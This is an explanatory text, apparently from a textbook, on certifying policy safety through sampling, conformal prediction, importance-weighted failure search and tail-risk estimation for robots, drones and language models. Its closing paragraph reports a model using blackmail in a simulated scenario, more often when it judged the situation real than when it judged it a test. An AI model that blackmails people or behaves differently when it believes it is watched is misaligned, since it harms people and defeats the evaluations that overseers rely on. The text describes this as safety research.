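This is a simple form of the scenario approach, a method from optimization under uncertainty. Step 4 uses the same formula as a test in which no run has a violation, but it counts environments instead of runs. If all 59 draws pass, the operator can state with 95% confidence that the policy meets its limit under at least 95% of the distribution.

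Even if that statement is true, the robot may fall more often than the operator expects. If it falls in every crossing at 5% of sites and in 5% of crossings at the others, its overall violation rate is 9.75%. An operator who cares only about the overall rate can draw a new site for every run and apply the ordinary 59-run test.

The result also depends on the distribution in step 2. If the operator draws θ uniformly from 0 to 0.01, every draw will pass, because the robot falls in at most 4.9% of crossings when θ is in that range. The operator would not learn from the test that the real value is 0.02.

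Even when the draws come from the right distribution, passing them is not evidence about the worst case. Suppose 3% of sites are icy, with θ = 0.4, and the rest are safe. There is a 17% chance that all 59 draws miss the icy sites, where the robot falls in 92% of crossings. If the uncertainty set included the icy sites, a robust constraint would require the policy to be safe there too.

For a single site with a fixed θ, the distribution can be a posterior, and the result then depends on the prior.

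### Allowing for errors in each test

On the ledge, a formula gives the fall probability for each θ. In a more complicated environment, step 3 requires its own trial, and a policy can pass that trial when it should fail.

Suppose the policy breaks its limit in a share b of environments, and the inner test approves it in such an environment with probability at most γ. A randomly drawn environment then produces a pass with probability at most

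1 − b(1 − γ).

If b = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, this is 0.9525, and the probability of 62 passes in a row is less than 5%. The operator therefore needs 62 environments instead of 59 to allow for inner tests that are wrong up to one time in 20.

False rejections are a greater practical problem. A policy with a 1% violation rate in every environment passes a 59-run inner test only 55% of the time and almost never passes all 62 such tests. An inner test that allows up to nine violations in 311 runs passes this policy 99.9% of the time, so the policy has about a 92% chance of passing in all 62 environments. This takes about 19,000 episodes in total, which is easy in most simulators but not with a real robot.

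### Certified policies for uncertain environments

*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) applies this idea when both the distribution of parameters and the transition probabilities in each sampled environment are unknown. In one example, a drone flies to a target past obstacles, and each set of weather conditions defines a separate environment. The drone can safely take a short route in light wind but needs a longer one in stronger wind.

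The method divides the sampled environments into a training set and a verification set. One way to train the policy is to compute intervals for the transition probabilities in each training environment, merge them into wider intervals that cover all of these environments, and plan for the worst case within those intervals.

In each verification environment, the method uses recorded runs to compute new intervals and then a lower bound on the policy's performance. The lowest of these bounds becomes the certified performance. A theorem gives an upper bound on the risk, which is the probability that the policy performs worse than the certified level in a new environment from the same distribution.

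The proof has to allow for invalid bounds. With 300 verification environments and an error probability of 0.0001 in each, the probability that all the bounds are valid is 97%, which is too low for an overall confidence of 99%. But the probability that at most one is invalid is 99.96%. The theorem therefore lets the user assume that a few bounds are invalid, in exchange for a slightly higher risk.

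For the drone, the method certified a 71.0% probability of reaching the target without hitting an obstacle. The policy's true probability in the worst of the sampled environments was 71.1%. With 99% confidence, the risk that the policy would fall below 71.0% in new weather was at most 2.7%. It fell below 71.0% in 0.3% of 1,000 new environments.

The gap between 2.7% and 0.3% comes mainly from requiring high confidence. On average, a new environment has a 1/301 chance, or 0.3%, of being worse than all 300 earlier ones, but an unlucky sample can leave the risk much higher. Even if every inner estimate were exact, 99% confidence would require a bound of 1.5%. The simple argument used for the ledge also gives 1.5% here, so the published bound is somewhat looser than necessary.

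Users can certify a higher performance level, at a higher risk, by ignoring the worst few verification environments. For the drone, ignoring five raised the risk bound to 5.2%, and ignoring ten raised it to 7.5%. The actual shares of new environments below the certified level were 2.3% and 5.7%. The theorem assumes that the number of ignored environments is fixed in advance, so a user who compares three choices and picks the most attractive should divide the error allowance by three.

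The intervals in these experiments are also only approximately valid, because Schnitzer and colleagues used Wilson score intervals, which rely on a normal approximation. When a transition is very rare, an interval meant to miss the true probability at most 0.01% of the time can miss it about 1.5% of the time, because a single occurrence raises the interval's lower end too far. Their later work on shared parameters, described earlier, uses exact Clopper–Pearson intervals.

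The experiments used up to a million runs in each environment, or as many as 300 million for verification alone. A real drone could not make a million flights under the same weather conditions. The researchers also chose the weather distribution, so the 2.7% applies to a real site only if its weather follows that distribution.

### Conformal intervals and reachable states

Another way to use an imperfect simulator is to measure its prediction errors and check whether the policy stays safe despite them. Ma and colleagues do this by combining conformal prediction with reachability analysis, which computes the states a system could be in after each step.

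The ReCORS method trains a neural network to predict the next state. From a given starting state, the network predicts a whole run under the policy, and conformal prediction places an interval around the predicted state at each step. The starting state counts as verified if none of these intervals contains an unsafe state. When safety means staying within fixed limits, such as a maximum tilt, the check only has to compare the ends of the intervals with those limits. More complicated safety rules require software for verifying neural networks.

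If a share v of N new starting states passes this check, the probability that a whole run is safe is at least

(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) (1 − α)(1 − δ).

The square-root term accounts for the limited sample of starting states, α for runs that leave their conformal intervals, and δ for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. The proof also requires intervals that are reliable for every fixed starting state.

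The experiments used N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if every starting state passes, the bound is only 83%, which allows a violation rate of up to 17%. No number of starting states would be enough to certify the operator's 5% limit, because the factor 1 − δ keeps the bound below 95%.

ReCORS also uses the intervals during training. It penalizes wide intervals and predicted runs that come close to unsafe states, and it lengthens the runs it tries to verify as training progresses. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, it guaranteed safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of the five other training methods provided a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. In two drone tasks, two of these methods matched ReCORS on verified safety, but only because their drones had learned to hover in place. They earned almost no reward, while ReCORS earned much more.

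Counting violations can be far more informative than the theorem for approving a finished policy. The method needs 1,000 runs in the true environment to calibrate its intervals. If none of them contains a violation, the exact binomial bound on the violation rate is 0.3% at 95% confidence, compared with 17% from the theorem. The theorem's bound is looser because it treats every run that leaves its predicted interval as a possible violation, even if the run was safe. The intervals are more useful for identifying risky starting states and training a policy to avoid them.

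### Steering tests toward failures

Random testing is inefficient when violations are very rare. Suppose the ledge is icy on 1% of days, and the robot falls in 10% of crossings on icy days and never on dry ones. Its overall violation rate is 0.1%. In 1,000 random crossings, the operator will see one fall on average, and there is a 37% chance of seeing none.

The operator can get a more precise estimate by testing mostly on ice and correcting for this with importance weights. If 99% of the test crossings are on ice, each icy crossing has a weight of 0.01/0.99, or 1/99. The robot falls about 99 times in 1,000 test crossings, and the weighted estimate is again 0.1%. Its standard error is about a tenth of the estimate, whereas with random testing it is as large as the estimate.

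This requires knowing where failures are likely. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict this, using records from earlier versions of the agent because the finished one failed too rarely. After 300,000 training episodes, one simulated humanoid fell only once in about 110,000 episodes. Its earlier versions had fallen much more often, so the network could learn from them which starting positions were difficult.

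To search for a failure, the method draws many starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. To estimate the violation rate, it selects starting conditions in proportion to their normal frequency times the square root of their predicted risk. If two starting conditions are equally common but one has 100 times the predicted risk, the method selects that one ten times as often. If the predictions are correct, this sampling minimizes the variance of the estimate.

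The table gives the number of episodes each approach needed. The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the last two are the numbers needed for an estimate within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time.

| Task | Random testing | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find a crash in simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find a fall of the humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the crash rate | 11,000 | 750 |
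| Estimate the fall rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Estimation gained less than search because it has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one it finds. The estimates also helped the researchers choose among 50 versions of the humanoid. Random testing found no failure in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the learned predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

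### When a search finds nothing

A search may find no failures because it tested the wrong conditions. In the icy-ledge example, suppose a loose stone also makes the robot fall in 0.5% of dry crossings, which raises the true violation rate to about 0.6%. Only ten of the 1,000 test crossings are on dry ground, so there is a 95% chance that none of them ends in a fall. In that case the weighted estimate is still 0.1%, about a sixth of the true rate. Ordinary random testing with 1,000 crossings would probably have produced about six falls.

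The estimate is correct on average because a rare dry fall would count 99 times. But most trials give an estimate that is too low, and their data don't show that it is.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes earlier agents failed in ways related to the final agent's failures, and that it would be insufficient if the final agent failed in entirely new ways. They checked their estimates against the true violation rates, which they measured by running millions of additional episodes. This would usually be impossible with a real robot.

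A simpler search in the same experiments shows how the assumption can fail. It replayed the starting conditions that had led to failures during training. For one humanoid, none of these produced another failure because the agent had learned to handle them, but it still fell from other starting positions.

The operator cannot apply the formula for clean runs to the results of a search, because a search does not draw its test cases at random. Even after 10,000 searched episodes without a failure, the violation rate could be high if the search never reached the conditions that cause violations. The operator can protect against this by drawing half the test cases at random from normal use. If the test has 118 runs and the 59 random ones are all clean, the 5% bound holds however badly the search performed. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest running both kinds of testing in parallel, which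 at worst doubles the amount of testing.

### Rare behavior in language models

Rare failures matter for language models because so many people use these models. A model that gives a harmful answer with probability one in a million will give one such answer a day, on average, if it receives a million queries a day.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the probability of a harmful answer to a given query. They first asked five small models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer to each, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when 10,000 answers per question were sampled at random.

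To avoid taking so many samples, they created an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each one by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the unsafe version's. Long answers could have extreme weights because the ratios for all the words are multiplied together, as happens in long episodes, so the method can use the unsafe version for only the beginning of an answer and the original model for the rest. The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

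The estimates depended heavily on wording. For one question, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about how the model will respond to users.

The method also requires access to the model's weights and an automated judge that detects harm. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behavior that the judge misses.

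In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead studied how the worst query in a large deployment compares with the worst in a small test. For each test query, they measured the probability p that it produces a certain behavior and computed the score −ln(−ln p). They then fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores were. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of queries.

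Suppose the worst query in 100 has p = 0.0001%, and the worst in 1,000 has p = 0.01%. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have p = 0.2% and the worst in 100,000 will have p = 1.7%. These forecasts are far above any p in the test, but they rely on that trend continuing.

The researchers tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 queries were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A developer can use forecasts this accurate as a warning that a problem is likely, but not as an upper confidence bound.

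Jones and colleagues also note that an optimizer searching directly for bad behavior may find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss common ones because it searches the wrong kind of input.

The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs no access to a model's internals, but it requires a graded measure of severity, such as answer length when the concern is excessive use of computing power. It draws random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, and creates variations of them whose results are at least as severe as the mildest one kept. It repeats the selection and variation until enough prompts reach the target severity.

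The probability of the target is the product of the shares that passed each stage. If the method keeps the worst 10% in each of three stages and half of the final set reaches the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05%. Ordinary sampling would need about 2,000 prompts to find one such case. A tester could use the same method for the ledge by measuring how far the robot leans toward the edge. Recording only falls would not work, because it would not distinguish a near miss from a safe crossing.

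The paper estimated such probabilities for 12 models with as few as 200 evaluations. But its prompts are token sequences chosen by a mathematical formula, and the estimates changed greatly when the formula changed. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will encounter the behavior.

### When conditions change

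A bound from tests applies to the conditions of those tests. If the robot later works in different conditions, the operator can correct the bound, provided the change has a known maximum size.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. A violation is one such event. If the distributions of episodes in testing and in use differ by at most ε, it follows that

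violation rate in use ≤ violation rate in testing + ε.

With a test bound of 5% and ε = 0.03, the corrected bound is 8%. Keeping the rate in use below 5% would require a test bound of 2%, which takes 149 clean runs instead of 59.

The correction can be almost exact. Suppose the robot was tested without snow, always falls in snow, and is used where it snows on 3% of days. If its violation rate on other days is 5%, its overall rate is 7.85%. The correction is more pessimistic when the operator knows which conditions have changed. For example, suppose the robot falls in 2% of crossings on dry days and 32% on wet ones. If the share of wet days rises from 10% to 13% and nothing else changes, the overall rate rises from 5% to only 5.9%. An operator who tests dry and wet days separately can recompute the overall bound when the weather changes.

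The same correction applies to the scenario approach. If the distribution of environments shifts by 3 percentage points, the drone's risk bound rises from 2.7% to 5.7%.

Adding ε is of little use when the safety limit is very strict. If the test bound is one in a million, a shift of 0.01% makes the corrected bound about 100 times higher. Bounding the relative change works better. If no kind of episode becomes more than 1.2 times as likely, the violation rate rises by at most a factor of 1.2. However, this assumes that the new conditions produce no kind of episode that was impossible in the tests.

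The test data alone cannot establish either limit, because the tests contain no information about future conditions. The operator has to justify ε with other evidence, such as weather records, and the 95% confidence level does not account for the possibility that the chosen ε is wrong.

A team can also try to make its tests resemble actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that gives a new language model the beginnings of real conversations and measures how often the model misbehaves in its responses. The method predicted rates after release better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did for six of nine categories of disallowed content. Its advantage over assuming that each rate would stay the same as before was much less clear, since it did better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average.

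All these bounds also assume that a policy behaves the same way in tests as in use, but a policy that recognizes a test may behave differently. In a simulated scenario that Anthropic published in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of runs when it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% when it stated that it was being tested.
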